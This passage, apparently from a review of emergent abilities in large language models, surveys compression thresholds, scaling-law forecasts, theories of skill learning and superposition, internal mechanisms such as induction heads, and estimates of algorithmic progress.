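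Ma and colleagues (2026), whose study Berti and colleagues summarize, compared about 40 such methods on Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models. Performance fell slowly at first, then collapsed after pruning had removed 55–65% of individual parameters, or 30–45% when it removed whole components. The collapse came at 20–30% for low-rank decomposition and below 3 bits per parameter for quantization. Peiyu Liu and colleagues (2023) had found much the same for quantization in the first Llama models. In-context learning, step-by-step reasoning and instruction following mostly survived at 4 bits, but at 2 bits accuracy often fell close to chance.

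Ma and colleagues found that larger models lost less accuracy when compressed, which they attribute to spare capacity in those models. At 2 bits, a model with 70 billion parameters lost 10% of its MMLU accuracy, while models with fewer than 10 billion lost at least 25%.

Newer results make the thresholds look much less fixed. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) reports that storing parameters in 3 bits ruined 12 of 14 models, raising their loss by 4.6 to 28 nats, but raised the loss of OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters by only 0.4 to 1.2. Pruning 30% of the parameters raised the same OLMo 3 model's loss on mathematics by 0.01 nats, but raised that of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters by 4.0. The two models are similar in size, so the difference must come from their design or training.

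The method of compression matters too. According to Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B*, a report on a commercial 27-billion-parameter model, a standard 2-bit format cut the model's score on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition to 57.5%, while PrismML's version, with only 1 bit per parameter, stayed at 87% or above. The 2-bit version still got 89% on a revised form of MMLU, so a short multiple-choice test would have missed most of the damage. *ACE-Compression* (2026) makes the more general point that average scores can remain acceptable after compression has weakened particular abilities, and that broad knowledge survives better than rare or detailed knowledge.

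Larger models can also be less robust than smaller ones. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the small number of components that models depend on to find information in their prompt. After damage of comparable size to those components, the rest of a small model made up for most of the loss, while larger models recovered much less. Ma's claim that developers can combine compression methods without changing each method's threshold is also in doubt. *Break Through the Compression Bottleneck* (2026) proves mathematically that the errors from quantization and low-rank decomposition are not independent, and reports experiments in which combining the two did significant harm.

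The most relevant test of what extra parameters add compares a compressed large model with a small one that takes up similar space. Ma and colleagues compressed a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to about the size of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The compressed model scored 55% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, while Llama 3.2 scored 45%. This would fit Huang's account, in which a large network learns things during training that a small one keeps losing. But the two Llama models also differ in generation, training text and training methods, so size is not the only possible reason for the gap.

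The small model also deserves the same treatment as the large one. *CoCurve* (2026) includes such a comparison between two Mistral models on twelve tasks:

| Model | Peak memory | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 24 billion parameters, 16 bits | 45.0 GB | 66.7% |
| 24 billion, 20% pruned, 4 bits | 12.1 GB | 63.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, 16 bits | 14.2 GB | 61.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, 4 bits | 4.5 GB | 61.7% |

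The compressed large model beats the uncompressed small one and takes less memory. But storing the small model with 4 bits lowers its score by only 0.1 points and cuts its memory to 4.5 GB, little more than a third of what the compressed large model needs. The large model's lead of 1.8 points over that version may simply reflect the extra memory. A fair test would give both models the same training text and the same final size in memory, which neither comparison does.

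## Trends and forecasts across many models

An emergent ability is usually defined as one that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. Researchers can test claims of unpredictability by making forecasts and checking them. They can also check whether sudden jumps appear across thousands of published models, instead of the handful on a typical chart.

### Thousands of leaderboard models

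Sun and Wang's 2025 analysis used 1,186 models from an earlier preprint, *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024). The models had between 10 million and 180 billion parameters. Their scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on the same six benchmarks for every model. For each benchmark, the 2024 team fitted a smooth curve to log score against log model size, allowing the curve to shift up or down for each architecture.

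Scores mostly rose up to about 7 billion parameters and became less regular after that, with no flat stretch followed by a jump. They kept rising on GSM8K and on Winogrande, a test of common sense, but wavered on MMLU and two other benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, scores ended lower than they began. Berti and colleagues report that in the later set of 4,569 models, which were tested on harder benchmarks, gains levelled off at around 84 billion parameters. Beyond that size, scores fell on three of the six benchmarks.

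This is weaker evidence against jumps than the number of models suggests. The MMLU curve did not rise until about 1.3 billion parameters, which looks like the flat stretch that the curves supposedly lacked. Sun and colleagues also write that models with as few as 10 million parameters have the abilities, but random guessing gets about 25% on three of the six benchmarks.

The models are not independent either. About 78% were fine-tuned or instruction-tuned versions of other models, and 54% used the Llama architecture. A fifth had between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters. Because the sample includes hundreds of versions of the same few base models, it provides little evidence about the effects of size, though it provides a lot about fine-tuning.

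The larger problem, as noted earlier, is that pooling families can hide jumps. Suppose that four families of models each jump from 0 to 80% on some task, but at different sizes because their training data differ:

| Parameters | Family A | Family B | Family C | Family D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 10 billion | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
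| 30 billion | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| 100 billion | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Each family's scores jump at a certain model size, but the average across families rises in a straight line because the jumps occur at different sizes. Adjusting for architecture does not correct for this, because it shifts a family's whole curve up or down rather than along the size axis. The leaderboard results are therefore evidence against a critical size shared by all models, but not against jumps within a family.

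Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, use the differences between model families. As Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain in *Capability Salience Vector*, the method reduces many published benchmark scores to a few underlying dimensions of capability and relates those to training compute. Each family can convert compute into capability at its own rate.

### What score a compute budget can buy

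*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at each level of pre-training compute, because the average model on a leaderboard may be badly trained. It fits an S-shaped curve for each of six benchmarks, using about 5,000 existing results and 2,400 new ones from models released between 2022 and 2026. At 10²⁴ operations, about three times GPT-3's training compute, the estimated scores are 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark.

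To test whether such curves hold over time, the team fitted them to the models of one period and checked them on those of the next three months. If a curve is right, 98% of the new models should score below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of that. However, this test barely penalizes curves that are too high, since a curve far above every model would be off by only 2 points. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. A second measure of error, which does penalize curves for being too high, was about a fifth lower for the S-curve than for the flat line.

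These forecasts extend in time but not in scale, because the team tested each curve only within the range of compute used to fit it. Even so, the curve for mathematics soon became outdated. In a separate analysis by parameter count, the estimated top score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest models in the data. Some of this improvement may come from training on more tokens, because the analysis holds parameter count fixed but not compute. But the larger gain on MATH fits the earlier evidence that better training helps small models more with mathematics than with recalling facts.

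Zhang and colleagues also reduced their scores to underlying dimensions, three of which accounted for about 95% of the variation. Only the first rose steadily with compute, so more compute seems to improve mainly one general factor, and the other differences between models probably have other causes.

One such cause is what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) call training on the test task. A developer who knows that models will be tested on multiple-choice questions can train them on many similar ones without using any from the test. If the larger models on a chart are also newer and have had more of this training, the chart will exaggerate the effect of size. It may even show a jump where small models merely had trouble with the format. When the team fine-tuned all the models on the same task-related data before comparing them, apparent cases of emergence gradually disappeared.

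Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower problem, inflated scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition among models released after the competition. These models did slightly better than earlier ones relative to their scores on an older mathematics test, but with 90 models the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The comparison would not detect the effect of general practice in competition mathematics, which raises scores on both tests.

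### Forecasting from models that score zero

Developers who want to forecast a larger model's performance often have only small models that score close to zero, and many different curves fit those scores. On AIME problems, a standard S-curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100%, but it scored 12%.

One solution is to measure small models' performance more finely. PASSUNTIL, introduced by Shengding Hu and colleagues in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), samples answers to a question until one or two pass. The success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts, so a model that first succeeds on its 5,000th attempt gets 0.02% instead of zero. The team used this method to predict the code-generation score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters before training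 it, with a deviation of 0.05%.

PASSUNTIL takes a lot of compute when success is very rare, because a model with a one-in-a-million success rate needs a million attempts on average to pass. It also does not suit multiple-choice tests, where a model guessing among four options soon passes by chance. On some tasks, the success rate rose faster than the standard scaling law implies, so finer measurement did not make every ability predictable.

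Another approach uses loss to predict scores. Chen and colleagues (2024) first fitted the relation between compute and loss, then fitted the relation between loss and score using only checkpoints that already did better than chance. They used models with up to 3 billion parameters to predict scores for models with 7 and 13 billion, with errors of about 5% and 10%. The method depends on the close link between loss and score that Du and colleagues found among models trained on the same text. It cannot predict when an ability will first appear, because it needs some models that already have it.

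Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when an ability would emerge by fine-tuning small models on the relevant task. Fine-tuned models rise above chance at a smaller scale than untuned ones, and more fine-tuning data lowers that scale further. The team fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated it to models with almost no fine-tuning data. In some cases, the extrapolation correctly predicted whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

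Ye and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on past BIG-bench results to predict the score for any combination of model family, size, task and number of solved examples in the prompt. It explained more than 95% of the variance in results it had not seen. But these results were chosen at random, so the network had usually seen others for similar models or for the same task. The test therefore measured how well it could fill in missing results more than how well it could forecast scores for models or tasks unlike those it had seen.

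### Giving small models hints

The longest-range forecast here comes from making the test easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models either the opening of a worked solution or a version with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced the choice of each token. With half the solution's words visible, models trained with only 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7% on GSM8K, while models without hints stayed near zero until about 10²² operations.

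The team then fitted one formula to all the scores, with and without hints:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-curve from 0 to 1. L and A are the curve's lower and upper limits, and F is a floor for models that cannot yet do the task. Because C and H are added inside the curve, a given amount of help has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. For example, if one unit of help is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute, a model trained with 10²⁰ operations and given that help should score the same as a model trained with 10²² operations and given none. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the ordinary test.

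The main test used Delphi, a series of models trained in the same way with increasing compute. The formula, fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 points. The actual score was 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and its prediction was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10²² operations. Hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across several model families and three benchmarks.

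The large model already existed, so this was not strictly a forecast. The team also chose the formula's shape to fit data that included the largest models. For the main comparison, van Adrichem and colleagues left out cases where every model scored zero or every model scored above zero. Delphi is the only one of their model families designed as a scaling series, so the thousandfold range comes from one series and one benchmark.

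Chance differences between training runs also make such forecasts less accurate. The team trained three copies of most Delphi models with different random seeds and averaged their scores. When the forecasts used a single copy at each level of compute, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

### Why forecasts fail

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast even when the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues explained why in a 2024 study of five model families and twelve benchmarks. The score depends on whether the right option is more probable than the specific wrong options offered, and the probabilities of those wrong options also change as models grow.

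Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.20 and the most likely wrong option 0.15, with the rest going to other tokens. A larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.35. The loss on the right answer falls from 1.61 to 1.20, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To predict accuracy, a forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of all the options, and those of the wrong options need not follow a simple trend.

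*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often task scores follow a simple trend. Scores lay close to a straight line on only 18 tasks (39%), after the loss was transformed by an exponential function. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear trend, or showed no trend.

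That percentage describes how well one kind of curve fits, not how many forecasts succeed. Scores that jump on a task may still follow an S-curve, which a forecaster could fit with enough data on both sides of the jump. But a curve that fits the available data closely can forecast poorly beyond that data.

The trends also depended on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. In another comparison, scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used more answer options and differed in other ways.

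Forecasting directly from compute removes the need to choose a text for measuring loss, but the training data still affects the results. Ge and colleagues trained two series of models with the same design and data sources, changing only the proportions of each source. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning. Predictions improved when the team gave more weight to the loss on tokens that matter for a particular ability. The mean squared error was around 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 percentage points. However, most of the text used to measure loss came from the same benchmarks, so the method needs examples of the task in advance.

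### From base model to finished agent

A forecast for a pre-trained model leaves out post-training, which can change scores greatly. Developers want to know which base model is worth the expense of post-training, but base models usually fail at agent tasks because they cannot yet use tools properly. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) still managed to test them by starting them partway through a task.

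The researchers took leading models' successful attempts at programming tasks and reran the tests after every code change to find the decisive step, the first one after which the program passed. They then gave each base model everything before that step. They measured the probability the model assigned to the successful edit, had it pick that edit out of a set that also included failed edits, and had it write its own edit.

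The first test ranked ten base models in almost the same order as SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, ranked their post-trained versions. The rank correlation was 0.964, which is what swapping three separate pairs of neighbours in a perfect ranking would give. HumanEval, an older test of writing short functions, had a correlation of −0.394, so it was not a useful guide to the SWE-bench Verified ranking.

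Ten models are a small sample, and different companies had post-trained them in different ways. When Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models identical further training, the order stayed the same, with scores of 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%. The method predicts how models will rank, but not their scores. Like hinting, it also needs another model or a person to have solved the tasks first.

Predicting gains on individual problems is harder. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared eighteen post-training runs of two small base models on up to 1,532 competition problems. Separate runs of the same base model largely improved on the same rarely solved problems, so the gains were not random. Yet measures available before training, such as how often the base model or a larger one solved a problem, explained only 30% of the explainable variation for one base model and 24% for the other.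 The two base models' gains across problems had a correlation of only 0.25, so results from one were a poor guide to the other.

### Is a forecast ability still emergent?

The Delphi models are a real example similar to the invented arithmetic case, in which a forecaster predicted a jump from a row of zeros. Every model below 10²² operations scored 2% or less on GSM8K, and the one at 10²³ scored 25.9%. Forecasts of this rise were poor when based on ordinary scores and good when based on scores with hints. If emergence requires surprise, the ability is therefore emergent under the first method but not the second.

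A change can be predictable and still be abrupt, as when water boils at a known temperature. A good forecast of a sharp rise in scores would make the rise unsurprising, but no less sharp for users.

Within one series of models trained on similar data, researchers have forecast benchmark scores or the appearance of an ability for models with about two to four times the parameters or compute. The thousandfold forecast suggests that much longer ranges are possible, but it needs to be confirmed on a series whose largest model has not been trained yet. Forecasts across model families are better at ranking models or estimating the best attainable score than at predicting how one new model will perform, and a new training method can make them obsolete within months.

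All these methods also require someone to choose the task in advance, and several need worked solutions or models that can already do the task. They can therefore show that a known ability was more predictable than it seemed, but not reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test.

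## Theories and internal mechanisms

A forecast can be right without explaining why larger models can do more than smaller ones. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, consider such an explanation essential. They use "emergence" as physicists do, to mean that a much simpler description of a system is enough to predict its behaviour. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows from bulk properties such as pressure, without knowing where each molecule is. The equivalent in a language model would be a small set of internal variables that predict its behaviour without reference to its billions of parameters. A benchmark curve, whether smooth or abrupt, cannot show whether such variables exist.

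Krakauer and colleagues expect at least some of five conditions to hold. Adding components may produce an organisation that can be described more simply (scaling). The system may change rapidly into a state that needs a new description, as water does when it freezes (criticality). It may form compressed internal representations and use them to work better (compression), or find a small set of building blocks for encoding regularities (novel bases). It may also use what it learned on one task to solve others (generalization).

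They also contrast two kinds of system. In a "knowledge-out" system, complex behaviour arises from simple parts that follow simple rules. For example, quartz produces a voltage when squeezed, a collective property of its atoms that nobody designed. In a "knowledge-in" system, such as a brain or a language model, much of the complexity comes from the environment, and learning adjusts each part individually. Training may therefore have built an impressive ability piece by piece. A computer program can fail until its author adds the last loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call the sudden improvement emergent.

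A transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board, which makes it a candidate for emergence as Krakauer and colleagues define it. They are not fully convinced, because there is only weak evidence that the model uses this representation to choose its moves. The example is also unrelated to model size.

A developer could object that this definition doesn't help predict when an ability will appear, because applying it requires looking inside a network that has already been trained. Krakauer and colleagues admit that they have no theory of which tasks need only a larger model and which need a reorganized one.

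The objection works against the definition but less well against the study of mechanisms. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* describes experiments from 2025 in which models gradually learned useful internal features while their scores stayed poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task. A researcher who knew which features to look for could have predicted the ability, at least within one training run.

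In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) define emergent intelligence by the limit that performance approaches as data, model size and training steps all go to infinity. They conclude that this limit exists for designs like GPT-2's but not for designs like GPT-1's. Developers cannot, however, use a limit at infinite size to determine which finite size is enough.

### Skills learned one at a time

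Other theories start from the smooth fall in loss and ask what a model gains along the way. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum could be a single fact or a method for adding numbers. They assume that a model either has a quantum or lacks it, that it learns the most useful ones first, and that the frequency with which text calls for them follows a power law. If the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then after n skills

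loss above the floor ∝ 1/n^α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss follows the same power law in model size.

For example, let α = 1, so that the k-th skill accounts for 0.608/k² of all predictions. Suppose each prediction needs one skill, lacking that skill adds 1 nat to the loss on that prediction, and each skill takes a million parameters.

| Parameters | Skills learned | Loss above the floor | Score on the 50th skill |
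|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0.392 | 0% |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.058 | 0% |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.0060 | 100% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.0006 | 100% |

A smooth loss curve can be the sum of many small jumps. For example, the 50th skill appears all at once at 50 million parameters, but only about one prediction in 4,100 needs it, so the loss falls only from 0.0123 to 0.0120.

Michaud's team got this behaviour from small networks trained on 500 parity tasks that appeared with very different frequencies. For each task, networks below a rough threshold size failed and larger ones succeeded, while the average loss followed a power law. However, the team had built the data to fit the theory's assumptions.

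Real text fits the theory less neatly, because in the Pythia models the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these tokens draws on many quanta. This explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small skills can account for any gradual curve. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run per size. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites newer work in which separating the loss by groups of examples revealed breakthroughs that were not visible in the average.

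The team also looked for quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would push its parameters in similar directions during training. In one group, the tokens all continued numbered sequences. Group size fell with rank roughly as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

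A sharper prediction is that if the exponent for parameters in a scaling law is α, the exponent for data should be α/(α + 1). Hoffmann's α of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, but the fitted value was 0.28. Muennighoff's refit gave 0.353 for both exponents, which is further from the 0.26 the theory implies for data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports an error in the same direction, with the theory usually underestimating how fast the loss falls with training steps.

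Part of the problem may be that the theory treats parameters only as storage. Larger networks also learn more from the same data, which the interference account of Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues would explain. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adapts the theory so that parameters and unique text jointly determine how many skills a model learns. The original theory also treats skills as independent, although some are prerequisites for others.

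### Combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, take the scaling law as given and ask what a lower loss implies about skills. They assume that understanding a passage requires a random set of skills drawn from a large pool, and that multiple-choice questions can test this understanding. Their example is a sentence about councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Working out who "they" are requires grammar, a grasp of cause and effect, and some knowledge of demonstrations. A model that cannot decide between the two groups incurs a loss on the question, while a person would incur none. The crucial assumption is that these errors closely track how far the model's loss is above the irreducible minimum.

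Hoffmann's formula implies that increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold roughly halves that part of the loss. Suppose this reduces the share of passages a model misunderstands from 10% to 5%. If the passages are joined two at a time, the larger model misunderstands some part of at most 10% of the joined passages. If each original passage needs k skills, each joined passage needs 2k, which can be counted as k random pairs. The larger model therefore does at least as well on pairs of skills as the theory guaranteed for the smaller model on single skills.

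The theory predicts that each such tenfold increase doubles the number of skills a model can combine at a given level of competence, from one to two, then four, then eight. The model cannot have seen all these combinations in training. With 10,000 skills, there are about 10³² ordered ways to pick eight, far more than the roughly 10¹³ tokens in a modern training set.

This is a theory of gradual improvement, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". Its conclusion depends heavily on skills being mixed randomly in text. If medical knowledge and chess tactics almost never occur in the same text, the theory guarantees little about combining them. It also cannot predict how fast the loss falls on a particular subject, such as mathematics, so it cannot predict when a named ability will appear. *Skill-Mix* (2023) points out that the theory does not need to specify what "combining" skills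 means. This makes the result very general, but a tester still has to decide what counts as success.

### Overlapping representations

In the quantization model, a language model too small for a skill lacks it completely. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) instead assumes that even a small model represents almost everything, but not clearly.

A transformer represents each token internally as a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. A width of three allows three directions at right angles to each other, so three features can each have their own. A fourth feature has to overlap with the others, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the rest. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Language models can hardly avoid it, since they must represent more than 50,000 tokens with a width of a few thousand at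 most.

When many directions spread out as evenly as possible in m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m. If interference from this overlap causes the loss, doubling the width m should halve the part of the loss that depends on model size.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea in small networks that compress a list of features and then restore it. They varied the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay. With little superposition, the networks kept only the most frequent features, and the loss behaved as in the quantization model. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the network's width for a wide range of feature frequencies, though not when a few features were far more common than the rest.

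They then compared the prediction with four published model families, including GPT-2 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The fitted exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Hoffmann's models also fit the theory fairly well. Their parameter counts grow as width to the power of 2.52, so the theory predicts a parameter exponent of about 0.40, and the measured value is 0.35.

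Liu and colleagues changed superposition directly only in the small networks. The published models also differ in depth, and the model families differ in training data, so the fit does not isolate the effect of width. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that the measurements cover only the final layer, which turns the internal representation into token probabilities. The measurements therefore cannot identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues did not study the effect of more data, and they expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters.

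This theory doesn't explain why an ability would appear suddenly. But it shows that a power law in the loss is poor evidence for discrete skills, because features that gradually become clearer can also produce one. An experiment could separate the theories by changing how often different features occur in the training data. The power law's exponent should change if models learn discrete skills, and should mostly stay the same under strong superposition. Both theories may be right about different things. The biographies that Gu and colleagues' models did not learn at all below a threshold look like quanta, while every model may represent common words, with less interference in wider models.

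### What researchers have found inside models

To decide between such accounts, researchers have to look at what trained networks compute. Much of this work concerns attention heads, the transformer components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

The best-known example is the induction head, which helps with in-context learning. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. After "7 4 9 2 7", it predicts 4. Michaud and colleagues report that Catherine Olsson and colleagues found such heads across language models and saw them form suddenly during training. The evidence from Olsson's team was causal for small attention-only models but only correlational for larger models.

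The repeated number series that Baherwani and colleagues gave to the Pythia models is more informative about the effect of size, because an induction head can do this task. With data held fixed, every run with 160 million parameters learned it but some smaller runs did not, so greater size made this skill more likely.

An induction head has to put almost all its attention on one earlier token, a pattern known as sparse attention. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) connect the formation of such patterns with long plateaus in training followed by sudden improvement, and Berti and colleagues describe the process as a feedback loop. If only one of 100 tokens in a prompt matters, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives that token 1%. The token then barely affects the prediction, so training only weakly reinforces attention to it. As its share grows, the training signal gets stronger and attention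 shifts to it faster. Zucchet's team made the jump happen earlier by repeating training data, which is a causal test of what triggers it. But they used small transformers and simplified tasks, and the mechanism explains a jump during one network's training, not between model sizes.

The abstract-pattern study that Berti and colleagues use as an example tested causation inside a large model. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 two complete patterns of random tokens, such as ABA, and the beginning of a third. The model completed the third pattern correctly 95% of the time.

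To find the heads responsible, the team wrote pairs of prompts in which the same token stood for A in one and B in the other. They copied a head's output from one prompt into the other and measured how far the answer shifted towards the other rule. The heads that mattered formed the three stages described earlier, from tokens to variables and back. Experiments that disabled heads also supported this account. This is good evidence that the model uses these variables. But the comparison with GPT-2, which lacked a robust form of the mechanism, does not isolate the effect of size, because the models also differed in data and generation.

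In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on similar patterns, changing only the variety of the data. To test for abstract variables, they replaced the internal signal for "A" with the one for "B" and counted how often the answer switched to the one given by the other rule. It almost never switched when the network had been trained on 200 different examples, and always switched when it had been trained on 100,000 or more.

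A larger vocabulary also raised the switch rate, from 5% when the patterns used 100 different tokens to close to 100% when they used 500 or more. With 100 tokens, raising the number of rules from 2 to 10 increased the rate to 95%. The mechanism still formed when Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, and they found the same signs of it in plain networks without attention.

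A network the size of the smallest GPT-2 can therefore learn abstract variables, so size did not prevent that model from learning them. However, Li and Webb trained their networks only on the task, so a model of this size might still fail to learn it from ordinary web text, where it must also learn many other patterns. Their networks also used only the first of Yang's three stages and produced the answer by a different method.

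The experiment also supports Krakauer's point about benchmark scores. Some networks solved new problems well although the switch rate was close to zero, so they must have relied on something other than abstract variables. When each token always played the same role during training, networks with a 100-token vocabulary did well on problems of that kind but failed when the roles were reversed. With small vocabularies and no such bias, abstract variables formed long after the scores had levelled off, which resembles the delayed generalization seen in other small networks.

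Berti and colleagues apply Krakauer's criterion by asking whether a simple internal mechanism tracks an ability, whether interfering with it changes the behaviour, and whether it predicts the behaviour without reference to the individual parameters. They report that researchers are beginning to supply such evidence for "a handful of abilities", but that most of the 137 they attribute to Wei and colleagues remain untested. The mechanisms above cover copying, retrieving one relevant token and completing abstract patterns. These contribute to in-context learning but fall far short of fully explaining it, and they explain even less about a score on MMLU or school mathematics. None of the studies identifies a mechanism that only a large model can form.

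## Gains without a larger model

Scale alone does not explain capability, because a model can improve while its size and pre-training stay the same. Better prompts, data and post-training have raised scores without adding parameters, although some of these gains depend on scale in less obvious ways. Small models can now do many tasks that appeared to require larger ones in 2022, and a narrower network can learn a task that appears more often in its training text.

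### Changing only the prompt

Changing the prompt can determine whether a model shows an ability, even though its parameters stay the same. In the 2023 experiments by Lu and colleagues, described earlier, GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon models needed solved examples in the prompt for nearly every task. According to Berti and colleagues, the two exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which depends on memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests grammar more than reasoning.

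Lu and colleagues concluded that most emergent abilities are in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. If they are right, scale is still part of the explanation, because in-context learning improved with size in the GPT-3 family, but scale would account for one ability instead of many.

Lu and colleagues also concluded that instruction tuning raises scores without producing genuine reasoning. Berti and colleagues doubt that this conclusion applies to newer models such as OpenAI's o3, which learned to reason before answering. o3 scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

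The prompt still matters for recent models that have had no post-training. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng et al., 2026) tested eight such base models with simple instructions and a more forgiving program for reading their commands. These changes raised average success on BFCL, a test of using software tools over several turns, from 5.6% to 15.6%. They made almost no difference on another tool-use test, where the models already scored 44%.

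### Better data and methods

Researchers usually express improvements in data and methods as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses this comparison to estimate that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five per year.

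For a broader estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(C) + b

where C is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the data and methods. Llama models of the same generation share a recipe, so comparing them gives k, which averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 per year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

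The share of progress attributed to compute rather than method depends on k, which is estimated from three generations of Llama with four models each. Llama 2 alone gives a yearly factor of 4, while Llama 3.1, whose capability rose least with compute, gives 20. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress.

Other estimates are just as uncertain. Epoch AI's article estimates a tenfold gain per year when post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its higher figure by tracking the model that reached each capability level with the least compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a two- to sixfold gain per year and reports that the training compute of the largest models grew about fivefold per year. On those figures, more compute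 and better methods contributed roughly equally.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which changes produced the savings. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team replaced the newer components of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed. Most changes individually saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes, including the switch from LSTMs (the usual design for language models before 2017) to transformers, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would give a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

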